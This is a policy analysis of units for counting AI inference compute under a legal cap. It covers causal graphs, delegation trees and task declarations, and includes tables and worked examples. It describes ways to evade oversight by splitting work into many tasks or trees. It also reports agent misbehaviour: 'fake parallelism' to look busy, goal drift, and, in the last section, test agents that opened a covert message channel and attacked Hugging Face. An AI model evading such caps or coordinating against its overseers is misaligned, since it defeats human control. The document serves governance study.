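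Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90 on its standard service, while some OpenAI customers can arrange for no retention. An investigator who suspects a link after two months may have only the invoices left. Longer retention would help, but it would also mean storing more data about every other customer.

Even after the provider links the 20,000 accounts, an official couldn't tell from the account records that stream d is a single project while the coding app's total comes from half a million separate ones. Both would show 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

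| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal, exchange of information, division of labour, joint results | Fair on each | Most customers have no reason to spread a group of agents over several accounts, but one account can serve many unrelated people |
| Existing records | Good | Providers already meter and limit every account |
| Privacy | Fair | Token counts are enough for one account, but linking accounts takes personal data |
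| Stability | Fair | Business accounts can last for years, but a network can replace closed accounts quickly |
| Cost of splitting | Poor | A group can divide its work among accounts and still share results |
| Harmless users | Fair | Chat users each have their own small total, but unrelated developers supply all of the largest one |

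## Counting by task or goal

A regulator who counts by task adds up all the runs that serve the same job or goal, whichever accounts, models or companies they go through. The 20,000 accounts in stream d then count as one system. The coding app counts as half a million systems, because its half-million developers write unrelated programs. A common goal is one of the four signs of collective agency, so counting by task comes closer to what the cap is meant to limit than counting by company, file of weights or account.

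Counting by task or goal is difficult because operators meter tokens, and a regulator cannot tell from a token count what the tokens were for. The regulator can try to trace which computations contributed to a result or ask somebody to declare the purpose.

### Tracing an output back to its causes

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre describes how to trace compute back from a single output, such as a report or a piece of code. The output's compute causal graph is the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed the output. It includes the computations used to train the model, prepare its input, and produce the output. If another AI wrote part of the input, the graph also includes the computations behind that part, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. An earlier computation with a physical path to the output stays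 in the graph unless there is a clear reason to think the output did not depend on it.

Output compute is the total FLOP in the graph, including the training of every network involved. The inference compute rate is the speed at which that total changes over a series of outputs:

R = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the output compute of two successive outputs, and t₁ and t₂ are the times at which they appear. Aguirre also gives a simpler version: the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between the two outputs.

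In this invented example, three agents test a piece of software. Agent A drafts a test plan, and an engineer rewrites most of it. Agent B runs the tests in the rewritten plan and compares the results with a table that another team's agents produced last month. Agent C writes the final report.

| Computation | FLOP | In the report's causal graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A drafts the plan | 2 × 10¹⁶ | No, because the engineer's rewrite cuts it off |
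| Agent B runs the tests | 3 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| Another team's agents produced the table last month | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| Agent C writes the report | 1 × 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| The developer trained the model | 10²⁶ | Yes |

Excluding training, the graph contains 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the engineer had only corrected the plan's spelling, the count would have continued through the edit and reached 1.1 × 10¹⁷. Whether agent A's work counts therefore depends on the meaning of "significant", which Aguirre does not define.

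Another problem with the rate is that it can include compute performed before the period it covers. Suppose the team's previous report appeared 1,000 seconds earlier, and agents B and C have done all their work since. They performed 4 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time, or 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the previous report did not use last month's table, the formula adds the table's compute and gives 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, although no chip worked on the table during those 1,000 seconds. Training compute can distort the rate far more. If agent C ran on a second model that the previous report had not used, and training that model took 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula would add 10²³ FLOP/s, a thousand times the cap.

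A statute can exclude old results and finished training from the rate by counting only the operations that chips perform during the interval. Aguirre's separate limit of 10²⁷ FLOP already covers training.

### Independent chats and the cluster shortcut

Aguirre's shortcut of using the speed of the whole cluster is reasonable when the cluster is working on one output, but on a chat service it gives a much higher figure than tracing. One user's question about a recipe has no bearing on another user's question about tax, so tracing gives each chat in stream a its own graph and a rate of 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If one cluster serves all 15 million sessions, the shortcut gives 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 15 million times higher. A law that allowed both methods would let each operator choose which figure to use.

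Tracing might not separate the chats either, if it is applied strictly. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change how the chips round numbers, so a physical path leads from one chat to another. Under Aguirre's presumption, the operator would need a clear reason for treating the chats as independent. That reason could be that the serving software is designed to keep each session's text apart, which an inspector can check without reading anyone's chats. The cluster figure could then be the default for operators who cannot show that they keep sessions separate.

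Text can also travel outside the operator's machines. A user may publish a chat answer on a website, where an agent working for somebody else reads and acts on it. The causal graph then connects the chat and the agent, but neither operator has a record of the connection.

### Osogami's objections

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) argues that inference compute is a poor basis for regulating advanced agents, partly because nobody can say where a single run begins and ends. An agent can store its results for another agent to use later, and the second agent may have no record that they came from an earlier run. Some agents also keep learning. Once such an agent has found a good series of steps by long search, it can retrain its model to produce the whole series at once. This replaces heavy inference with training, followed by inference that uses little compute.

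Several parties may also run the same agent on the same problem without knowing of one another. If the agent searches partly at random, more runs mean a better chance that one of them finds the best solution. They also mean a greater risk that one finds a loophole and breaks a critical constraint. If each run has probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of n independent runs does is

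1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a risk of one in a thousand per run, a thousand runs give a 63 per cent chance.

Counting by causal graph resolves most of this in principle. It includes every computation that contributes to a result, even across separate runs or companies. It also includes fine-tuning along with inference, so an operator gains nothing by relabelling the same operations. But it would not add together the thousand separate runs, as a rule based on goals would, because none of them could have changed another's output. The test in this report requires joint action, which is a reason to count them separately, but the danger Osogami describes is real and a cap on connected systems would not address it.

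Osogami would limit the number of steps an agent may take on its own. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, whatever the starting conditions, a regulator could allow 100 actions before the agent must stop or consult a person. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not individual tokens. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

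When agents work together, Osogami would join their sequences into an action graph and limit its size in the same way. A central controller could keep the count, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami admits having no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

This proposal avoids the need to measure FLOP, and the count has a clear starting point because a person's involvement resets it. But an inference cap is meant to stop AI from acting faster than people can respond, and this limit doesn't restrict speed. A permitted sequence of 100 actions could take a day or a second, so the proposal could supplement a cap but not replace one.

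Aguirre and Osogami both rely on a person to mark the end of a stretch of machine work, but practice suggests that this is a weak marker. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that half of the turns taken by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, last less than about 45 seconds, where a turn is the work between starting and stopping. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who have completed 750 sessions. If a click of approval reset the count, an operator could pay staff to click. Work should count as new only after a person changes its direction, and an official would have to look at the work to tell whether that had happened.

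### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI carried out one of the largest known single tasks in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, and the company's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens on this problem.

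That is an average of 410,000 tokens per second, or about 41 per agent. OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if we assume the sample provider's figure of 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, writing the output took 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the cap.

The agents also had to process input tokens. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a billion tokens from one engineer's use of Claude Code over ten weeks. For each token the model wrote, it processed 13.4 new input tokens and reread about 260 cached ones. These ratios may differ between coding and mathematics, but the ratio of new input to output gives a rough correction.

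| Assumptions for the Navier–Stokes run | FLOP/s | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, 100 billion active parameters | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.08% |
| Output and new input, 100 billion active parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2% |
| Output and new input, 1 trillion active parameters | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 12% |
| Cost of $5 million at $2 per H100-hour, chips at a quarter of peak speed | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 7% |

The last row is a check based on the money spent. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", and $5 million is an assumed figure within that range. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI gives as the typical price of an H100, that would pay for about 28,000 H100s over the 88 hours. Public prices give a similar sum. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI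 used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rates, so the 130 billion would cost $6.5 million.

The estimates leave out the computation used to process cached text, and they are averages, so the peak was probably higher. Even so, the run most likely stayed well below 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The cap would have allowed this run, in which a group of agents settled a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. The limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* might have stopped it, but only if the model was very large.

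The task in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to define. OpenAI first set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics, and on a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that fluid flow stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution, and partway through it replaced the model with a further-trained version. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and put them into new prompts. Afterwards GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours writing a version of the proof that a computer could check.

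The task used 300 billion output tokens if the goal was to solve any of the problems, and 130 billion if it was to solve Navier–Stokes. The causal graph of the proof includes the Euler work, since the agents received its result, and probably includes unsuccessful groups whose ideas reached the successful group. It excludes groups whose work never reached that group.

The human prompts could reduce the count much further. If a follow-up prompt is a significant change, the graph stops at the last one and omits everything before it. But Codex did the consolidating, so the prompts mainly passed AI output from one set of agents to another. A rule would need to specify that selecting or forwarding AI output does not change it. Aguirre's text does let human choices reduce the count in one respect, because it excludes the training of models that people tried and then discarded on their own judgement.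 Applied to inference, the same exclusion would omit thousands of agents following approaches that staff later rejected, even though they worked at the same time toward the same goal.

Osogami's limit would treat the run differently again. Each agent's record looks modest at 270 messages, but the action graph has 2.7 million entries. If only actions that affect the outside world count, the total falls to almost nothing, because the agents read a stored copy of the internet, ran code and wrote to each other.

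### Who declares the task

Because tracing is so demanding, a practical rule would probably start with a declaration of what the compute is for. The customer knows this best but may want a low total. The operator has less reason to care about any one customer's total but often does not know what the customer is doing.

In several products, customers already define what counts as one piece of work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* lets customers state how many tokens a model should use across a series of steps, with a minimum of 20,000. The model receives a countdown of the remaining tokens and adjusts its work to fit, but it can exceed the budget. If the customer's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, the server loses its count of the tokens used, and the customer has to supply it.

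A stricter version exists for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) explains that the platform adds up the token cost of every thread in a session, including those of subordinate agents, and pauses the session when it reaches the customer's limit. In Avilla's demonstration, a research agent with a limit of 10 cents stopped at 12 cents, because the platform lets the request that crosses the limit finish. With a limit of $5, the agent completed the job for $1.83. This is close to a working cap on a task, and a regulator could ask for the same mechanism with FLOP/s in place of dollars. But the customer decides what goes into a session, and the platform does not add up costs across sessions.

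The software company Docker gives its agents similar budgets. Each new session starts with a full budget, and restarting the server also resets it, even if the agent then resumes a stored conversation.

Sometimes the agent decides when a task ends. OpenAI's *Codex app commands* describes a command for setting a "persistent goal". According to Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Codex then keeps working until it either judges that it has achieved the goal or uses up its token budget.

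A goal usually contains smaller goals, so whoever writes the rule has to choose a level. The engineer whose records Vartziotis and colleagues studied made 752 separate requests in 42 sessions, on six lines of work. The average task used 1.3 million tokens if a task is a request, 24 million if it is a session, and 165 million if it is a line of work. A single request is too small a unit. The amount of stored text that the model reread at each turn grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a request, so most requests built on what came before. A goal as broad as "improve our products" would cover everything a company does, and counting by task would become counting by operator.

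An agent can also stop pursuing its declared goal. Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent starts to serve a smaller goal at the expense of the main one. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks results and keeps rejecting answers that already meet the overall goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managed a simulated hedge fund and mostly kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they continued from the records of weaker agents that had drifted. Goals also changed during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, discussed in a later section. A declaration made at the start would need updating as the work went on, and the agents might not report the change.

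### Cutting one project into many

Under a limit on total compute, a customer could evade the limit by finishing one task and calling the continuation a new one. A limit on speed is less vulnerable to this, because work done on Monday adds nothing to the rate on Tuesday. Splitting a project into consecutive tasks helps the customer only if each task is shorter than the averaging period. For example, a five-minute task at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s averages 10¹⁹ FLOP/s over an hour, a tenth of the cap. Officials should therefore average over the time a task is running. Osogami's limit on actions is easier to evade this way than a speed limit, since each new task would restart the count.

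The main danger to an inference cap is dividing work into tasks that run in parallel. If the sample provider declared its research project as 1,000 tasks of 1,000 agents each, every task would run at 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the reporting level, even though the agents would do the same work and exchange the same results as they would under a single declaration.

Officials could not treat dividing work into smaller tasks as proof of evasion. OpenAI's *Prompting* advises customers to break complex work into "smaller, focused steps" because Codex handles them better and people can review them more easily. A law could require customers to declare together any tasks that exchange results while they run. This rule would again use the causal graph, but in a simpler form, because officials would only need to know whether information passed between two running tasks.

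### What officials would have to read

Aguirre argues that enforcing the limits need not be intrusive, and that oversight could rely on telemetry (automatic readings from the hardware) "with no direct access to data or models". Counting by operator can meet that condition, but telemetry does not show whether two groups of agents serve the same goal. Checking a declared task therefore requires reading instructions, messages or results.

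Providers find it hard to group requests by task, even in their own records. Anthropic can follow a whole job in Claude Code because it makes the product. For customers who connect their own software to its models, it has "no reliable way" to link separate requests into sessions, so its study examined nearly a million actions individually. Anthropic had a model classify them because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the data. The classifier could estimate how risky an action looked but not whether it was real, and Anthropic believes that many apparent data thefts were tests.

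A model could do the same for a regulator by reading the text and reporting only whether two tasks appear to share a goal. That would expose less than a human reader would, but a machine would still be reading private work on the state's behalf, and it would make mistakes. It would also need the text, which the provider may not have kept. Anthropic's task budgets, for example, are open to customers whose agreements prevent the company from keeping their data after it sends a response.

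Officials could limit their reading to a small number of cases. If the law required a declaration only for work above 10¹⁶ FLOP/s (about 500 fast agents at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token), the sample provider's chat users would never have to declare anything. Officials could then use token counts and records of shared files to choose which tasks to examine, and would read content only with a warrant or a similar safeguard. This would work for projects whose owners declare them honestly or keep them in one place. The accounts in stream d are each too small to reach the threshold, and they share their results where the provider can't see them, so officials would need to discover the project by other means before they could count it.

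### The sample provider's totals

If officials know the true purpose of every run, counting by task gives the following figures.

| Stream | Tasks | Copies per task | FLOP/s per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 15 million chats | 1 | 6 × 10¹² |
| b. Coding app | 500,000 programs | 1 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| c. Research project | 1 | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| d. Outside project | 1 | 200,000 | 1 × 10¹⁹ |

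The research project runs at a fifth of the cap and the outside project at a tenth. They are the only two tasks above the reporting level of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the two groups of agents in the provider's traffic that work toward a common goal. Calculating a total by any of the other four units doesn't require correctly judging the purpose of the work, but none of the three examined so far identifies these two groups.

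The provider is within the law under this count, although it would break a cap on each operator. Its research project could grow from 1 million agents to 5 million before it reached the limit. The provider could also run ten unrelated projects of that size if it had the chips, since a cap on each task doesn't limit the number of tasks.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal, exchange of information, division of labour, joint results | Good on each | Agents on one task usually work together, and agents that work together usually share a task, provided officials know what the task is |
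| Existing records | Poor | Some platforms meter sessions, but providers cannot reliably link separate requests, and no record covers a task that spans several companies |
| Privacy | Poor | Token counts do not reveal a goal, so officials must have people or software read users' text |
| Stability | Fair | Large projects can last for days or longer, but goals shift and agents move between them |
| Cost of splitting | Poor | A customer can declare one project as many tasks, and the agents can go on sharing results |
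| Harmless users | Good | Each chat and each developer's program has its own small total |

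## Counting by coordinating agent

A regulator who counts by coordinating agent begins with an agent that no other agent started, follows each start or assignment down to the agents below it, and compares the whole group's compute with the cap. Whenever one agent starts another, some software has to record where the second agent should send its result. The regulator uses these links, so officials don't have to judge what the work is for.

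### How a lead agent runs a group

In the usual design, a lead agent reads the request, writes a plan and starts a helper for each part of the job. The helpers work at the same time, each with a memory of only its own part, and send short reports to the lead agent, which merges them or orders more work. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes one such system, which searches for information.

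Willison quotes Anthropic's own figures comparing a team of agents with a single agent. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 helpers did 90.2 per cent better than Claude Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Part of the team's advantage may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

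Helpers can have helpers of their own. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes coding software, built a web browser with agents at several levels. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When its job is too large, it starts subplanners, which can start further subplanners. Workers at the bottom each write code for one task and send a report to the planner that assigned the task.

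In Cursor's system, the root planner has no information about which workers take its tasks, or whether any do, and the workers have none about the larger project. Only the surrounding software links a task to the planner that wrote it, so an inspector could learn little about the group from the agents themselves. A rule that counts only the agents a planner starts directly could miss these workers, so it also has to count agents that are assigned the planner's tasks.

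### Adding up a delegation tree

Engineers call a structure like this a tree. The agent at the top is the root, an agent that gives out work is a parent, and those that receive it are its children. The total for an agent a and everything below it is

F(a) = f(a) + Σ w(a,c) × F(c)

Here f(a) is agent a's own FLOP/s, the sum runs over its children c, and w(a,c) is the share of its work that c does for a. This share is 1 if c has only one parent.

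In the invented tree below, every agent produces 100 tokens per second at 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

| Level | Agents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 1 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Helpers | 5 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Agents that two of the helpers started, three each | 6 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Agents that one of those six started | 4 | 8 × 10¹³ |
| Total | 16 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Suppose one of the six agents on the third row, which has no children, searches a database and also takes requests from a second tree. The second tree has ten agents of its own, running at the same speed. The database agent spends a quarter of its tokens on the first tree and the rest on the second. The law could treat it in three ways.

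| Treatment of the shared agent | First tree | Second tree | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in full in both trees | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Divide it by tokens | 3.05 × 10¹⁴ | 2.15 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Merge the trees | One total of 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The 26 agents perform 5.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so counting the shared agent twice overstates the total. Merging is correct if the agent carries results from one tree to the other, because the two groups are then working together. It would not work as a general rule, because a million unrelated customers who used the same search agent would all become one system. Dividing by tokens is the better default, with merging reserved for cases where officials can show that results pass between the trees.

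Officials also have to convert each agent's tokens to FLOP before adding them up, because agents in a tree may run on different models. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that a newer version of Cursor's system uses leading models for planning and faster, cheaper ones for coding. If the other 15 agents in the first tree processed the same number of tokens on a model a tenth the size of the lead agent's, the total would fall from 3.2 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

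### From a hundred helpers to several hundred

Moonshot AI sells one of the largest lead-and-helper systems. Its *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* describes the first version, from January 2026, which could run up to 100 sub-agents and make more than 1,500 tool calls on a task. The company's *Kimi K2.6* describes an April update that raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. The service now runs on a newer model, Kimi K3, with the same limit of 300 sub-agents, according to the company's *Agent Swarm*.

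Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning and left the helpers unchanged. It had to keep the lead agent from giving the whole job to one helper and from creating pointless tasks that made it look busy, a fault Moonshot calls "fake parallelism". Because some agents in a tree may contribute nothing, counting agents is a poor substitute for counting FLOP/s.

Moonshot's sub-agents report only their main conclusions to the lead agent. The company also planned to let them talk to each other directly. A record of parent and child agents would not include those messages, but they would not change the total if both agents belong to the same tree.

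Three hundred agents at 100 tokens per second each would use 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with the sample provider's models, so more than 16,000 full swarms would fit under the cap. Cursor's system is similar in size, since most runs peaked at several hundred agents at once, though the browser project made 10 million tool calls in a week.

### When a script gives the orders

The coordinator can be a program rather than an agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a Claude Code feature in which Claude writes a short program that starts the agents, passes results between them and controls what runs next. One run can use dozens to hundreds of agents. The guide suggests a lead agent for "a handful" of long-running sessions.

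According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the programmer Jarred Sumner used such scripts to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers for each file, and produced about 750,000 lines of code. The project took eleven days from its first saved change to the merge.

The first time a script runs, officials can treat the copy of Claude that wrote it as the lead agent. But a user can save the script and run it again as a command. In the second run, the user starts the script and the script starts the agents, so there is no lead agent. If officials applied the definition of a coordinating agent literally, they would count several hundred cooperating agents as several hundred systems.

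To fix this, the rule should let a program count as the root of a tree if it coordinates agents, either by giving them parts of one job or by passing one agent's results to another. Anthropic's scripts do both. A chat service's servers do neither, but they open a session for each user, so if the rule covered every program that starts an agent, all 15 million sessions in stream a would share one root.

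### Projects with no lead agent

Some groups need no coordinator of either kind. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler without a lead agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared repository.

An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the repository software rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished a task, it merged its work with the others' and deleted the file. A loop then started a new session in its place. The new session had no memory of earlier work and relied on notes in the repository.

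Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, although it used an existing compiler, GCC, for one early stage on one of them.

The method worked poorly when the task was hard to divide. When many separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But building Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler, which gave each agent different bugs to find. He also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. Carlini therefore did some of a lead agent's work in advance.

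Cursor had less success without a lead. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early design in which equal agents claimed tasks through one shared file that only one agent could change at a time. Agents kept the file locked for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Replacing the locks with a looser check removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Carlini used a separate file for each task, which may have prevented similar delays. The two projects also differed in their models and kinds of work, so they do not show how well leaderless groups perform in general.

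The largest group of agents described so far may have had no leader either. OpenAI calls the system behind the Navier–Stokes proof one of "coordinating agents", meaning agents that coordinate with each other, and describes groups whose members exchanged messages. It mentions no agent in charge of the 10,000 agents. Codex summarised the groups' best ideas for new prompts, but it hardly counts as the lead agent, since OpenAI's staff ran that step.

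The table compares these projects, using 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for all of them. The figure for the swarm assumes 100 tokens per second per agent. The figures for the compiler and the proof are averages and don't adjust for cached tokens.

| Project | Coordinator | Agents at once | FLOP/s for the group | Largest total when counted by coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's swarm at full size | Lead agent | 300 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
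| Carlini's compiler | None | 16 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group | None named | about 10,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Because the Navier–Stokes group has no lead agent, it counts as 10,000 systems, each far smaller than one of Moonshot's swarms, even though the whole group used about 200 times as much compute as a swarm. A cap on coordinating agents would also give developers a reason to prefer leaderless designs. Leaderless groups can also form without a developer planning them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that this happened in the Hugging Face incident, where agents used a shared message board.

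A regulator could treat the shared store as the coordinator and count every agent that writes to it as part of one system. That would work for a private folder like Carlini's. On a public code-hosting site, the same rule would group millions of strangers' agents together, and officials would again have to ask which of them were working on the same thing.

### Who holds the record of the tree

For groups that do have a lead, software engineers already have a standard way to record which agent started which. Under Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, the first request in a job gets a random trace identifier. Requests that result from it carry the same identifier, along with the identifier of their parent request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source logging project, collects such records and has conventions for noting the model and the number of tokens in each call. With a complete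 set of records, an official could group them by trace, rebuild the tree from the parent identifiers and add up the tokens without reading any prompts.

In practice, the set is often incomplete. The standard allows a service to discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, and busy services commonly keep only a sample of their records. The standard provides no signatures, so a customer could divide one tree into a hundred by giving each branch a new identifier.

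The records are also split between companies. Cursor logged every message, action and command output with a time stamp so that it could replay a whole run. The agents in these experiments ran mostly on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could answer each request without knowing about the tree. Cursor had the links between agents, and OpenAI had its own count of the tokens. An inspector would have to get both records and match them request by request.

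Operators can see the whole tree when they run the coordinating software themselves. Moonshot's service creates the sub-agents on its own platform. Claude Code's progress view lists the agents in each phase of a workflow, and Anthropic's hosted agents already have a spending limit that includes the agents under them. A regulator could ask operators of products like these to report one extra total per tree, which would take little work.

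Signed records would make false reporting harder. Ansari found that two of the four large providers surveyed sign part of what an agent does when it calls a tool. Anthropic signs the reasoning that leads to the call, and Google also signs the call itself. If a customer's software leaves out a required signature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request. OpenAI checks that calls have the right format, and AWS keeps an audit log, but neither signs each call.

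Ansari gave this control the top rating for readiness, though a second reviewer rated it one step lower. These signatures let a provider confirm that its own model produced the text. Outsiders cannot verify them, and they do not identify the agent that started the caller. A signed chain of delegation would identify that agent, but Ansari left such chains out of the survey's twenty controls because none of the four providers offered them and at most one academic source described them.

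*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related idea, which is to give each running instance of an AI system, such as one particular chat session, an identifier that lets those who deal with the instance look up information about it. After an accident, an investigator could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may access and trace their actions.

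Both efforts mainly concern accountability for what an agent does. To support an inference cap, the record would also need the parent's identifier and the compute used. Even then, accurate records for Carlini's 16 agents would list no parent, because the agents had none.

### Assigning work to another company's agent

A tree of agents can extend beyond one company. In Claw Groups, a research preview from Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 assigns work to agents that users bring from any device, "running any model", and gives a stalled agent's task to another. Moonshot can record the assignment, but it does not meter the compute of an agent that runs on another company's model. That company meters the tokens and may see only an ordinary customer request.

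A tree of agents that starts at one company and extends to a second could therefore exceed the cap even though each company records a total within it. Counting by operator has the same problem when a group rents from two operators.

The law could require the first company to send a tree identifier with the assignment and the second to report the FLOP/s it is using for that job, including any work it passes on. Neither would have to reveal its prompts or the structure of its own group. But the first company would have to trust the figure, unless an inspector could check it against the second company's billing records. Ansari cites research designs for verifying requests that pass through several services, which might eventually make some of that trust unnecessary.

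Such a rule could treat ordinary trade as a connection, since an agent that buys a translation is giving work to another company. Dividing a shared agent's compute by tokens keeps the effect small. The buyer's total rises only by the compute spent on its own order, and the translation company's other customers aren't counted with it.

### The sample provider's totals

| Stream | Trees | Agents or sessions per tree | FLOP/s per tree |
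|---|---|---|---|
| a. Public chat service | 15 million | 1 | 6 × 10¹² |
| b. Coding app | 500,000 | 1 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| c. Research project | 1 | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| d. Outside project | 200,000 | 1 | 5 × 10¹³ |

The research project is the only tree above the reporting level. Counting by coordinating agent keeps the project together even though half of it runs on model N, which a count by weights would not do. It also doesn't require the project to have a customer, as a count by account does. The chat users and developers stay separate, and nobody has to read their text to separate them.

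Counting by coordinating agent treats each of the outside project's agents as a separate system, so the project is no longer counted as a whole. Each agent runs at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is 2.5 times the rate of a single coding agent and 1/20,000 of the reporting level. As with counting by account, the project could grow past the cap without raising the total for any one system.

The provider could also make its research project harder to detect by having staff start 1,000 lead agents by hand. The project would then become 1,000 small trees, much as it could be declared as 1,000 small tasks under a count by task, and the trees could exchange results through a shared repository. How much this would slow the project depends on the work. Cursor's early experience suggests that agents get much less done without a lead to divide the hard tasks, but here each group of a thousand agents would still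 have one.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal, exchange of information, division of labour, joint results | Fair on each | Agents under one lead nearly always work together, but a leaderless group counts as many separate agents |
| Existing records | Fair | Platforms that run the coordinating software can see the tree; otherwise the customer holds the links and the operator holds the token counts |
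| Privacy | Good | Parent identifiers and token counts are enough |
| Stability | Fair | Helpers may last only minutes, but a lead agent can run for days |
| Cost of splitting | Fair | Removing the lead can slow a group badly, though shared files or several smaller leads can replace it |
| Harmless users | Good | Each chat user and each developer has a separate small total |

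## Testing the units on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. They had no customer, common assignment or appointed leader. The incident is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report in August, and on the same day the AI evaluation non-profit METR and the safety lab Redwood Research published the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

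### Five days in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. From 7 July it started tens of thousands of agents, each with one task and its own closed environment, and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators put the share at 30 to 40 per cent, and OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

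All the agents could fetch software from one internal package store. Late on 8 July, an agent whose task was impossible left a request for help there. Other agents found it and replied, and the store became a message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was more than 70,000 messages and files.

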